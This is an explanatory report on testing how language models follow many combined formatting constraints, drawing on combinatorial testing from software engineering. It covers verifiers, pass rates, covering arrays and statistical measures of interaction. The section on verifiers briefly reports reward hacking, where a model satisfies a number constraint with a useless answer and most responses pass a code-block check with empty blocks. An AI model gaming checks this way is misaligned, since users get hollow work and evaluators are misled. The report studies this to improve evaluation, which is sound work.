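# Testing whether language models follow combined instructions, using combinatorial interaction methods

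## What is being tested when instructions are combined?

A large language model writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. People usually add instructions about the text, such as to keep it under 150 words, use three paragraphs and include a certain word. A company that builds a product on a model may also set a dozen standing rules. Research on instruction following measures how well models comply. Combinatorial testing is an older method from software engineering for finding faults that appear only when certain program settings are combined. A tester can apply it to language models by treating each instruction as a setting that can be on or off in a prompt, and choosing prompts that cover planned combinations of these settings.

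### Constraints and verifiers

A constraint is one checkable requirement on a response, such as "use exactly three paragraphs". The task, such as "write to the landlord about the heating", is separate from the constraints on how the response must look. A verifier is a program or judge model that checks whether a response meets a constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) represents a program verifier as a function of a constraint and a response that returns 1 if the response satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise.

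Much of the field's practice goes back to IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Its prompts use 25 kinds of "verifiable instructions". "Write 450 to 500 words" is verifiable because a few lines of code can count the words, but "Write with a funny tone" is not.

Program checks take little compute and return the same result every time, but they can misjudge edge cases. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model must end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If it puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text make a plain string match fail. They added a second, looser check that strips such marks and also tries the response without its first or last line. This check accepts some good responses that the first one rejected, but also some bad ones, such as a text that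 meets its word limit only after losing a line. IFEval also had bugs. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a prompt that asked for the "#" character at least four times but was checked with a counter that accepted only letters. Another prompt contained a conflict, a set of constraints that no response can satisfy together, because it required a sentence to be repeated word for word, commas included, and also banned commas.

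*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) describes a larger audit, which examined 55,962 failures reported by 30 program verifiers and found discrepancies in 10.2% of them. In the most common discrepancy, a model avoided the letter "j" throughout and then added a note saying that it had avoided "j". A few errors arose only when two constraints were combined. Asked for a numbered list and for no digits, models wrote "one. Mouse, two. Rabbit", which follows both instructions, but the list checker rejected it because it looked for digits. Such errors are rare (126 cases), but they deserve special suspicion in a combinatorial test because they look like the failures the test is meant to find, in which a model satisfies two constraints separately but not together.

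Careful work can lower verifiers' error rate. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 verifiers with labels from people who had not seen the verifiers' verdicts. After one bug fix, 18 verifiers matched the human labels on every response, and the other wrongly rejected three of 15. The samples were small, with 15 to 31 responses per verifier.

Even a correct verifier checks only its own constraint, so the usefulness of the answer has to be measured separately. Yoon and colleagues show that DeepSeek V4 Pro, when told to include exactly five numbers, passed by returning only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Without that constraint, the same model explained the matter well. Vasileva found that the code blocks were empty in 82.4% of the responses that passed a code-block constraint.

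No simple program can check tone or content, so testers use a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and assesses whether it follows the instruction. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared code with a judge model at picking which of two responses followed an instruction better. Where the worse response broke a rule on length, format or keywords, code was correct in 60.6% of cases and the judge in 31.5%. Where it broke a rule on style or content, code was correct in 13.2% and the judge in 48.1%. The judge did particularly badly on keywords and length, which involve counting.

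Judge models can be unreliable even on a single constraint. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met, and judge models agreed with 77% to 86% of the labels. Because 555 of the labels (85%) were "met", a judge that approved everything would have done about as well as the best one. The judges were weakest on partly met constraints, which they tended to mark as met. Over five runs on the same response, the proprietary judges gave differing verdicts on roughly 3% to 15% of constraints, and one small open model did so on 35%. Another reason to avoid judges in tests with many constraints, according to Vasileva, is that the judge may lose track in the same conditions as the model under test. For combinations, program checks are therefore the better starting point wherever the constraint allows one.

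### Two pass rates

The load of a prompt is the number of constraints in it. Take three responses to prompts with a load of three:

| | No commas | Four bullet points | All lowercase | Meets all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| Response 2 | pass | fail | pass | no |
| Response 3 | pass | pass | fail | no |

The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual constraint checks that pass, here seven of nine, or 78%. The all-pass rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint in their prompt, here one of three, or 33%. If a pass is scored as 1 and a fail as 0, the per-constraint rate is the average of all nine entries. The all-pass rate is the average of the three row products, where a row's product is 0 if any entry in it is 0.

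The all-pass rate depends on how the failures are spread across responses as well as how many there are. If both failures were in Response 2, the all-pass rate would rise to 67%, while the per-constraint pass rate would still be 78%.

Zhou and colleagues call the two rates instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, though other papers use different names. The gap between them can be very wide. In Vasileva's tests, which used loads from one to twelve, Llama 3.1 405B had a per-constraint pass rate of 46.4% and an all-pass rate of 12.4%. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the fifteen models, had 79.8% and 64.2%. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also reports that the gap widens as load grows, with the all-pass rate falling steadily and the per-constraint rate falling less. The all-pass rate matters more to someone who needs every rule followed, since a letter that follows nine rules out of ten still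 needs fixing. The per-constraint rate is more useful for finding which rule was broken.

### A writing assistant with ten options

Suppose a writing assistant offers its users ten optional constraints, each with a box to tick.

| Short name | Instruction in the prompt | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| three paragraphs | Use exactly three paragraphs. | three blocks of text with blank lines between them |
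| word limit | Use at most 150 words. | word count of 150 or less |
| no commas | Do not use commas. | no comma anywhere |
| keyword | Include the word "budget". | "budget" occurs |
| banned word | Do not use the word "very". | "very" does not occur |
| title | Include a title in double angle brackets. | text inside double angle brackets |
| bullets | Include exactly four bullet points. | four lines that start with a hyphen |
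| lowercase | Write everything in lowercase. | no capital letter |
| closing phrase | End with "thank you for reading". | the last four words match |
| no digits | Do not use digits. | no character from 0 to 9 |

The first nine instructions adapt types from IFEval, and the tenth comes from Vasileva's list. When an instruction is "off", the prompt leaves it out, so with "no commas" off, the response may or may not contain commas. The ten instructions don't conflict. A short lowercase note about a budget, with a title, four bullets and the right ending, can meet all ten, and a response that meets all ten also meets any selection from them.

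Each of the ten boxes has two states, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to fill in the form. The ten constraints form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Each pair has four settings (both on, only the first on, only the second on, both off), which makes 4 × 45 = 180 pair-value combinations. According to NIST, the US standards institute, n parameters with v values each have v^t × C(n, t) combinations of t values, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters from n. The ten constraints also form 120 triples, which have 2^3 × 120 = 960 triple-value combinations.

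A tester could run all 1,024 prompts, since Vasileva gave each model 4,527. But every further constraint doubles the total. Twenty constraints give 1,048,576 combinations, and Vasileva's 36 give about 69 billion, of which 1.25 billion have exactly twelve constraints on. The word limit might also take several values, and the assistant has to write about more than one topic. Each combination also needs several responses, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run. The number of pairs grows much more slowly, to 190 with twenty constraints and 630 with 36, which makes it attractive to test every pair instead of every full combination.

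*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) uses almost the same example for software, a word processor with ten text effects such as bold and underline, each on or off. These effects also have 1,024 combinations, and 13 tests are enough to include every combination of settings for any three effects.

### The vocabulary of software testing

In software testing, a parameter is anything the tester can set, such as an input or a configuration option, and a value is one of its settings. Here each constraint is a parameter with the values on and off, and each prompt is one test. The verifier corresponds to what testers call the oracle. Kuhn and colleagues treat the lack of a good oracle as a central difficulty, because even a large number of tests is of little help if the tester cannot tell right results from wrong ones.

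A t-way combination is a particular choice of values for t parameters. "No commas on, bullets off" is a 2-way combination, and the writing assistant has 180 of these. The phrase sometimes means only t constraints present together, which gives 45 pairs. The wider sense accounts for failures that depend on a constraint being absent. For example, a model might avoid commas only when it can break its text into bullets.

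Interaction strength is the smallest number of parameters that must take particular values together to trigger a failure. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with code whose faulty branch runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, which makes the strength two. For the assistant, if the model never includes the closing phrase when instructed to, the failure has strength one. If it leaves out the phrase only when bullets are also on, the strength is two, and if the word limit must be on as well, the strength is three. The analogy with software is loose, because a program's failure comes from a faulty line that the right inputs normally trigger every time. A language model has no such line, and a combination of instructions may only make a failure more likely.

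The word "constraint" can confuse anyone who reads both literatures. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a rule about which parameter values may go together, for example that superscript and subscript cannot both be on. Such a rule prevents what this report calls a conflict.

### A covering array in four rows

A covering array is a test set in which every t-way combination of parameter values appears at least once. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) defines it as a table with N rows and k columns, filled with v different symbols, such that in any t columns every possible sequence of t symbols appears in at least one row. Each row is a test and each column is a parameter.

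The smallest interesting case has three on/off parameters and t = 2. Exhaustive testing would take eight prompts. Four are enough:

| Prompt | No commas | Bullets | Lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

There are three pairs of columns to check, and each must show all four settings. Reading down the rows:

- No commas and bullets: off/off, off/on, on/off, on/on.
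- No commas and lowercase: off/off, off/on, on/on, on/off.
- Bullets and lowercase: off/off, on/on, off/on, on/off.

All twelve pair-value combinations appear, each exactly once. This takes at least four rows, because each pair of constraints has four possible settings and a row shows only one of them. No prompt has all three constraints on, so these four prompts cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when all three are combined. Prompt 1 has no constraints, which leaves the verifier nothing to check. The equivalent row in a software test can still be useful, because a program can crash with every option off.

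Whether such an array is worth using depends on how models fail. Suppose a model avoids commas in 90% of responses when that is the only constraint, and keeps to lowercase in 90% when that is the only one. If the failures are independent, both constraints should hold in about 81% of responses to a prompt that asks for both. An observed rate of 80% would fit that prediction, while a rate of 40% would mean that the constraints interact. If a prompt includes all ten constraints and each holds 95% of the time, independent failures would still leave only about 60% of responses with everything right. So a model that seems to follow each of ten instructions alone may break one when they are combined, even if the instructions don't interact.

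Testing combined instructions should establish whether a failure needs a particular combination of constraints or whether a tester could have predicted it from each constraint alone. Ten careful single-constraint measurements would be enough to predict most failures of the second kind, so testing planned pairs would add little. The same measurements will miss a failure that needs the combination, however often the tester repeats them. Software testers have long assumed that failures depend on combinations, and that most failures involve combinations of only a few factors.

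## Why do software testers expect faults to involve only a few parameters?

The evidence for this assumption comes from counts of real failures. A fault is a flaw in a program, and a failure is a wrong result, which appears only when the inputs trigger the fault. Testers had practised "pairwise testing", which covers every pair of parameter values, for years, but no one checked how many failures need three or more values together until NIST began doing so in 1999.

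A single parameter value or a combination of two triggers most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three, four or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. The most complex failures in the early studies needed four to six values, depending on the system. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a web page last updated in June 2025, no failure involving more than six has been found since.

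### Counting the conditions behind a failure

Researchers read failure reports and counted the conditions needed to reproduce each failure. Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, began with 383 recalls that manufacturers issued between 1983 and 1997 because of software problems in devices such as insulin pumps and cardiac monitors. Only 109 of the reports had enough detail for a count. One failure involved two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute. Just three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four.

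*An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) reviewed 194 bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and 171 for the Apache web server. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reviewed 329 error reports from a large distributed database that NASA was building for scientific data. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* adds data on network security software from a 2006 dissertation by K. Z. Bell. All of these are natural faults, meaning that programmers made them by accident.

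The collection also has one set of seeded faults, which researchers planted on purpose. Kuhn and Okun (2006), in *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, used 41 faulty versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Three versions were duplicates or harmless, which left 38 faults to find. Kuhn and Okun ran test sets that covered all pairs of values, then all triples, and so on, and recorded how many faults the tests had caught by each stage, instead of counting the conditions behind each fault.

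The table gives the cumulative percentage at each interaction strength, from the 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues.

| System | Reports or faults | Origin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | natural | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 329 | natural | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web server | 171 | natural | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
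| Web browser | 194 | natural | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Network security | not given | natural | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | 38 | seeded | not given | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

In the browser, for example, one condition was enough to trigger 29% of the failures, and one or two were enough for 76%. The seeded row isn't quite comparable with the others, because a test set that covers all pairs also contains many triples and can catch a 3-way fault by chance.

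The guide gives separate figures for 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a program unavailable. A single value triggered 93% of them, and three values were enough to trigger practically all of them.

### A faulty line behind two conditions

The medical device failure shows how such a fault can arise in code:

```
if altitude == 0:
    if volume < 2.2:
        (faulty line)
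```

The faulty line runs only when both conditions are true. A test with altitude 0 and volume 5 enters the outer branch but misses the fault. A test with altitude 0 and volume 1 triggers it, and in this simple case the device's other settings don't matter. A covering array therefore needs to include that pair only once, in any row, with any values in the other columns.

One possible reason so few conditions control whether a faulty line runs is that programmers write simple conditions. The 2010 guide reports on 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions in aircraft software. Of these, 74.1% contained one variable, 19.6% two and 4.5% three. Only 19 conditions contained more than six variables, though one of those had 19.

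Most of the failures in the table involved more parameters than this. Nesting explains some of the difference, because each condition in the example has one variable but reaching the faulty line depends on both variables. The guide's own explanation is that testing had already removed many of the simplest faults. The NASA database was still in development, and its failures match the aircraft conditions most closely.

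Kuhn, Kacker and Lei derived a condition under which covering enough combinations of parameter values guarantees that the tests run every branch of the code.

### Pseudo-exhaustive testing

The term comes from circuit design. A circuit output usually depends on only some of the inputs, so engineers can divide the circuit into segments and test each segment exhaustively. Kuhn and Okun apply the idea to software. If no fault in a program needs more than t particular values to trigger it, a covering array of strength t includes every combination that could trigger a fault, and running it is in a sense as good as testing every possible input. The collision-avoidance module had 230,400 possible inputs after the researchers reduced each parameter to a few values. They needed only 4,220 of these to cover every 5-way combination.

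That reduction is why the term includes "pseudo". A parameter such as volume can take thousands of values, so testers divide its range into classes that they expect the program to treat alike, and test one value from each. If a tester picks 3 and 5 to represent volume, no covering array of any strength will find the fault that occurs only when volume is below 2.2. The guarantee holds only if the list of parameters and values is correct.

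Making that list can take some thought. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, describes a find-and-replace function that failed when the search text and the replacement text were both one character long. The function has only two inputs, but there are too many possible texts to list. The useful parameters are properties of the text, such as its length and whether it contains quotation marks.

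The outcome must also be repeatable. If the same inputs sometimes pass and sometimes fail, the array can include the pair that causes the fault and testers can still miss it. Kuhn and colleagues (2004) therefore exclude software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events, such as that of the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where one such sequence blocked critical processes. In *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found that "Mandelbugs", which depend on indirect factors and are hard to reproduce, tended to need more factors than easily reproduced bugs.

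The next requirement is a reliable oracle, because a slightly wrong dose is harder to notice than a crash. Finally, every fault must be triggered by a combination of t or fewer parameters, and a tester can't know in advance whether this is true.

The collision-avoidance experiment shows how easily one of these assumptions can fail. The 5-way tests alone caught 36 of the 38 faults, and the 6-way tests alone caught 37. The table reaches 100% because it counts every fault caught by any of the test sets so far. A complete 6-way test set would catch every fault that six or fewer of the chosen values always trigger. So at least one fault probably needed more than six values, and a smaller test set caught it by luck.

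### Is the rule an accident of the data?

People can only report the failures they encounter, and they encounter those that depend on few parameters more often. Suppose every parameter has ten equally likely values. A fault that needs two particular values will appear in one input out of 100. One that needs eight will appear in one out of 100 million, and may never be noticed. The lack of reported failures involving more than six parameters is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that such faults don't exist.

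The samples are selective in other ways too. Two thirds of the 342 medical recalls with a known type of fault lacked enough detail to count the conditions involved, and none of the recalls involved a death or serious injury. Kuhn and Reilly used only browser bugs that developers had rated critical and already fixed, and they acknowledge that easy bugs may be over-represented. Their counts could also be too high or too low. People who reported server bugs often listed all their settings, including irrelevant ones, which inflates the count. A report that names one function as the trigger may leave out several conditions that the function sets.

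I would put more weight on comparing combinatorial tests with exhaustive ones than on collecting more bug reports, because the comparison doesn't depend on what users happened to report. Kuhn's 2016 slides describe 36,626 tests of how browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, covering every combination of the chosen values. A 4-way set of 1,818 tests, just under 5% of the total, found all the failures. The 2-way and 3-way sets each produced 27 failing tests, against 72 for the 4-way set, so a tester who stopped at 3-way tests because they produced no more failures than 2-way tests would have stopped too early. The full set is still exhaustive only for the values that the testers chose.

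The percentages also vary widely between systems. A single value triggered 68% of the failures in the NASA database but only 17% in network security software. The 2010 guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. Results can also differ within one program. Kuhn and Reilly cite tests of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Covering single values and pairs caught 88% of the bugs that led to incorrect plans or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interface.

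The 2004 study suggests looking at the failure history of similar software and testing one level higher. If no failure in that kind of program has ever taken more than four values to trigger, the tester covers all 5-way combinations. This is sensible, but it helps only where such a history exists.

The interaction rule is a generalization from programs that people have studied, so its value for a new system depends on how closely that system resembles them. It isn't a theorem, since anyone can write a program that fails only when ten settings have particular values, and the aircraft condition with 19 variables shows that real programmers sometimes write complicated code. Kuhn calls the early data "certainly not conclusive", and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* acknowledges that even 6-way testing can't guarantee finding every defect.

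### How testing changes the mix of faults

Some of the variation between systems may come from how much testing each has had. *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) models this effect using assumptions about how many variables the branch conditions in code contain and what proportion of t-way combinations the tests have included so far. New software starts with mostly simple faults, because most branch conditions contain few variables. Tests soon include nearly every individual value, but take much longer to include most combinations of three values. The simple faults therefore disappear first, and the remaining faults involve more parameters on average.

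A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Take 100 faults whose strengths roughly follow the aircraft conditions, and suppose every parameter is on or off. A random test has a 1 in 2^t chance of triggering a particular fault of strength t, so the fault survives N tests with probability (1 − 1/2^t)^N. After five tests, with each fault repaired once it is found:

| Strength | Faults at the start | Chance of surviving five tests | Faults left | Share of those left |
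|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 3% | 2.3 | 22% |
| 2 | 20 | 24% | 4.7 | 46% |
| 3 | 5 | 51% | 2.6 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 72% | 0.7 | 7% |

Faults of strength one fall from 74% of the total to 22%. The cumulative percentages are now 22, 68, 93 and 100, close to those in the browser and network security rows above. At each strength, the number of surviving faults falls exponentially with the number of tests. Kacker and Kuhn likewise obtain the standard exponential model of software reliability as a special case at each strength, and report that their full model closely reproduces the observed distributions.

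The number of users also fits this account. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn estimates that the NASA database had tens of testers, the medical devices hundreds of users, the server and browser tens of millions, and the network software hundreds of millions. The share of single-value failures falls in nearly the same order, from 68% and 66% to 42%, 29% and 17%.

Five systems are a small sample, however, and they differ in size and purpose. The 2004 study compared software in development with software already in use and found no clear difference in the complexity of their failures. It also points out that simple faults can survive until they do serious damage. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, and a zero in one database field crashed the network of the warship USS Yorktown. Release alone evidently doesn't remove simple faults,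 because someone has to run the program with the values that trigger them.

Pairwise testing may therefore become less effective as a program matures. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2014), in *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, found that the mix of fault strengths can significantly affect how many faults a test set detects. A pairwise set that catches most faults in a first version may catch few of those left after years of use.

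### What changes with a language model

The aircraft data give a reason to expect low interaction strengths in ordinary programs, but that reason doesn't apply to a language model, which has no branch for a particular pair of instructions. It computes each next word from the whole prompt, using the same network of numerical weights whatever the instructions are. Failures might still depend on pairs, or they might become slightly more likely with every instruction the user adds. In the second case, no small set of instructions would be the trigger, and there would be no basis for assuming a maximum strength.

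Repeatability also fails, at least when the model chooses its words partly at random, as most deployed models do. If a pair of instructions causes a failure in 30% of responses, a covering array that includes the pair once will miss the problem 70% of the time.

The list of parameters is also harder to complete. The writing assistant has ten boxes to tick, but the topic, the wording of each instruction and the order of the instructions may matter too. A tester who varies only the boxes could miss faults that depend on these other parameters, like someone who tests find-and-replace without considering the length of the text. The assumption that each test can be marked pass or fail holds best, provided that a program can verify the constraint.

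Kuhn's 2016 slides contrast software testing with the older statistical design of experiments, which began in agriculture. In a field trial, the result is a quantity such as crop yield, and an interaction between seed and fertilizer raises or lowers it. In software, the result is a pass or a fail, and an interaction changes the path through the program. Language models fall between the two because each response passes or fails, but a combination of instructions changes the proportion that fail. An interaction therefore has to be measured as a difference in failure rates.

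## What counts as an interaction between two instructions?

Suppose a model breaks the "no commas" rule more often when the prompt also asks for four bullet points. Some papers on instruction following would call this interference, and others a tension, a conflict or an interaction. They use the same words for quite different findings, which need separate names:

- A conflict is a set of constraints that no response can satisfy together, such as "do not use the letter e" and "include the word telephone".
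- A load effect is a rise in failures that comes from adding a constraint to the prompt, whichever constraint it is.
- A presence effect is the change in one constraint's failure rate when a particular other constraint is in the prompt.
- Co-failure is the tendency of two constraints in the same prompt to fail in the same responses.

### Conflicts

A tester can find a conflict by logic, without running a model. Vasileva generated prompts with a program that rejects sets of constraints no response could satisfy. Some of these sets contain no conflicting pair. For example, a response can satisfy any two of "exactly 50 words", "exactly six sentences" and "at least ten words in every sentence", but not all three, because six sentences of at least ten words need at least 60 words. The program rejected about 32% of random sets of four constraints and about 98% of sets of twelve.

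When constraints conflict, a model cannot satisfy them all. *ConInstruct* (2025), which tests models on contradictory instructions, found that models satisfied the original constraint significantly less often when a contradictory one was added. This helps show which instruction a model gives up, but it is not evidence that the model has trouble combining instructions.

Adding a constraint can lower performance even when the instructions don't conflict. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) adds a "self-evident" constraint to a task, meaning one that the model's successful answer already met. Models then did significantly worse at the tasks.

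### Presence effects and load effects

For two constraints A and B, the presence effect of B on A is

P(A fails | B present) − P(A fails | B absent),

with the same load in both groups of prompts. Where B is absent, another constraint takes its place. Here are some invented failure rates for "no commas" in the writing assistant:

| Prompt | "No commas" fails |
|---|---|
| no commas alone | 10% |
| no commas and one of the other eight constraints (average) | 18% |
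| no commas and bullets | 38% |

Adding bullets to the prompt raises the failure rate by 28 points. A typical second constraint would have raised it by 8, so 8 of the 28 points are a load effect. The other 20 are the presence effect of bullets.

A presence effect at equal load compares B with the constraints that could have taken its place. At a load of two, "no commas" has nine possible partners, and their presence effects must add up to zero. If bullets have an effect of +20 points, the effects of the other eight add up to −20, even if all eight do some harm. A negative value therefore means only that a partner is less harmful than the average alternative.

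Published comparisons often mix these effects. The experiments with self-evident constraints compare a task alone with a task plus a constraint, so the difference includes any load effect. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) keeps the load equal by comparing selected pairs, such as a word count with a number of bullet lists, with random pairs. But it compares how often both constraints pass, which also depends on how hard each constraint is. If two constraints each pass 70% of the time whatever their partner, and fail independently, both will pass in 49% of responses. If random pairs average 70%, the selected pair falls 21 points short without any interaction. The paper acknowledges the opposite problem, that a pair of easy constraints can beat the average even if they hinder each other.

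*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, "pairwise constraint compliance", the share of responses that follow both constraints. This share alone can't show how strongly two constraints interact, which is its intended purpose, because a low value may only mean that one of them is difficult.

### Which of these resembles a software fault?

The presence effect counts as an interaction between two instructions. In the medical device, an altitude of 0 led to a failure only when the flow was also low, and no other setting could replace the low flow. A load effect, by contrast, can come from adding any constraint. A conflict resembles a pair of settings that a program doesn't allow together, and co-failure resembles two symptoms that may have a single cause.

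Epidemiologists have worked out when failure rates alone can establish this kind of dependence. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, define a "sufficient cause interaction" as one where, for some individuals, an outcome would occur with both exposures but not with just one of them. Let p11 be the outcome's rate with both exposures, and p10 and p01 its rates with only the first or only the second. If nothing else differs systematically between the groups, such individuals must exist whenever

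p11 − p10 − p01 > 0.

For instructions, let the exposures be "A is in the prompt" and "B is in the prompt", and let the outcome be "the response breaks A after the prompt asked for it". This outcome can't happen when the prompt leaves A out, so p01 is zero and the expression reduces to p11 − p10, the presence effect. So if the presence effect is positive, in some runs A fails with B but would have passed with another partner. The size of the effect is a lower bound on the share of such runs, which is at least 20% in the table.

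A nonzero effect shows that B matters on at least some topics, but an effect of zero might mean either that B never matters or that it causes failures on some topics and prevents as many on others. A software fault is the extreme case of a nonzero effect, in which the failure rate goes from 0% to 100%.

A presence effect also doesn't show how the failure happens, and the apparent failure may be one of the verifier errors described earlier. In Vasileva's audit, 503 of the wrong verdicts occurred because a code block required by one constraint interfered with the verifier for another, for example by adding to the sentence count.

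### Co-failure and the independence baseline

The usual measure of co-failure is the phi coefficient. The tester takes only prompts that contain both constraints and sorts the responses into four groups:

| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | a | b |
| A passes | c | d |

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Phi is 0 if the failures are independent, 1 if the constraints always fail together, and −1 if exactly one of them fails in every response. Constraints with different failure rates can't always fail together, so their phi can't reach 1. With failure rates of 10% and 40%, the highest possible value is 0.41.

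The independence baseline is the expected rate of passing all constraints if they fail independently. It is the product of their individual pass rates, so two constraints with pass rates of 70% and 80% have a baseline of 56%.

Two invented cases show how far co-failure and presence effects can come apart. In the case "B harms A", A fails 10% of the time without B and 30% with it, while B fails 20% of the time either way. In the case "shared cause", each constraint fails 20% of the time with or without the other, but when the prompt contains both they always fail together. Out of 100 responses to prompts with both constraints:

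| | B harms A | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 6 | 20 |
| Only A fails | 24 | 0 |
| Only B fails | 14 | 0 |
| Both pass | 56 | 80 |
| Presence effect of B on A | 20 points | 0 |
| Phi | 0 | 1 |

In "B harms A", ad and bc are both 336, so phi is zero. Adding B triples A's failure rate, but A then fails at the same rate whether B passes or fails.

"Shared cause" could arise if a limit on output length cut off one response in five. Each of those responses would lose both its last bullet and its closing phrase, although neither instruction makes the other harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a similar problem in Vasileva's tests, which required models to mark where their final answer began and ended. When DeepSeek left out the marks, the verifiers checked its reasoning as part of the answer, and all the constraints tended to fail at once. Its per-constraint pass rate and all-pass rate were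 both 22.4%.

Co-failure of this kind raises the all-pass rate. In the "shared cause" case, the baseline is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, but the actual rate is 80% because both constraints fail in the same responses. Vasileva interprets phi the opposite way, expecting negative values for pairs that are "easier together than independently". For given pass rates, a negative phi means that fewer responses meet both constraints than the baseline predicts. Vasileva also found mostly weak correlations and concluded that pairs hardly interfere with each other, but phi alone can't support that conclusion, as the "B harms A" case shows.

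Phi can also be positive because the tester has mixed different groups of responses. Suppose one model fails each of two constraints 10% of the time, a weaker model fails each 50% of the time, and within each model the two failures are independent. If a tester pools equal numbers of responses from both models, each constraint fails in 30% of them and both fail in 13%, compared with the 9% expected under independence. Phi is then 0.19, though it is zero for each model. Vasileva avoids this by calculating phi separately for each model and at fixed load. Mixing easy and hard topics could have the same effect.

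The independence baseline also depends on where the pass rates come from. In "B harms A", pass rates from the joint prompts give a baseline of 56%, which equals the observed rate. If A's pass rate comes from prompts without B, the baseline is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the 16-point shortfall shows the harm. If the pass rates come from single-constraint prompts, the shortfall also includes any load effect.

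Vasileva's own baseline was too low at a load of one. With only one constraint, it should match the actual all-pass rate, but it was 26 points lower. This is probably because the baseline used pass rates from prompts of every load, and constraints pass less often at high loads.

### The verdict depends on the scale

Whether two effects interact depends on how the tester expects them to combine. Suppose "no commas" passes 80% of the time in prompts with neither bullets nor the word limit, and 40% of the time with either one of them, with other constraints keeping the load equal. There are at least three reasonable predictions for prompts with both:

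| How the effects combine | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|
| Subtract both drops in percentage points | 80 − 40 − 40 = 0% |
| Add both changes in log-odds | 10% |
| Multiply by both ratios of pass rates | 80 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% |

The odds are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a failure, so a pass rate of 80% means odds of 4, and 40% means odds of 2/3. Each constraint alone divides the odds by 6. Both together would divide them by 36, leaving odds of 1/9, or a pass rate of 10%. Adding changes in log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds ratios.

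If the observed pass rate is 20%, there is an interaction of 20 percentage points on the subtraction scale and none on the multiplication scale. If it is 10%, there is no interaction in log-odds, but the rate is higher than subtraction predicts and lower than multiplication predicts.

The same can happen with real data. VanderWeele and Knol give the risk of lung cancer as 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the separate increases predicts a risk of 1.5% with both, which is lower than the observed risk, while multiplying the risk ratios predicts 5.8%, which is higher.

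If two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. VanderWeele and Knol therefore consider it uninteresting to report only that an interaction exists. They recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative measures, and preferably the underlying rates, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Percentage points suit a tester who wants to know how many more responses will fail. The independence baseline uses multiplication because the probability that independent events all occur is the product of their individual probabilities.

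The difference grows with the number of constraints. In the earlier example, ten independent constraints that each pass 95% of the time all pass together about 60% of the time. Subtracting 5 points for each constraint predicts 50%, so a tester who used subtraction would find an interaction of about 10 points even though the constraints are independent.

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code and varied the output format, the persona assigned to the model and the urgency of the request. They calculate the interaction term by subtracting a predicted success rate from the actual one. The prediction is the baseline rate plus the changes that the three factors cause separately. A negative term means that the combination did worse than predicted, and the term reached −12.2 points in one combination. If each factor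 does some harm alone, the prediction from multiplying the ratios is never below the additive one, so a result below the additive prediction is also below the multiplicative one. This isn't guaranteed if some factors help and others harm.

Jadhav and colleagues call their measure a three-way interaction, but it also includes interactions between any two of the factors. If a JSON format and an expert persona together lower the score by 12 points more than expected, and urgency makes no difference, the term for all three is still −12. To establish an interaction strength of three, they would also have to test the pairs and subtract their interactions.

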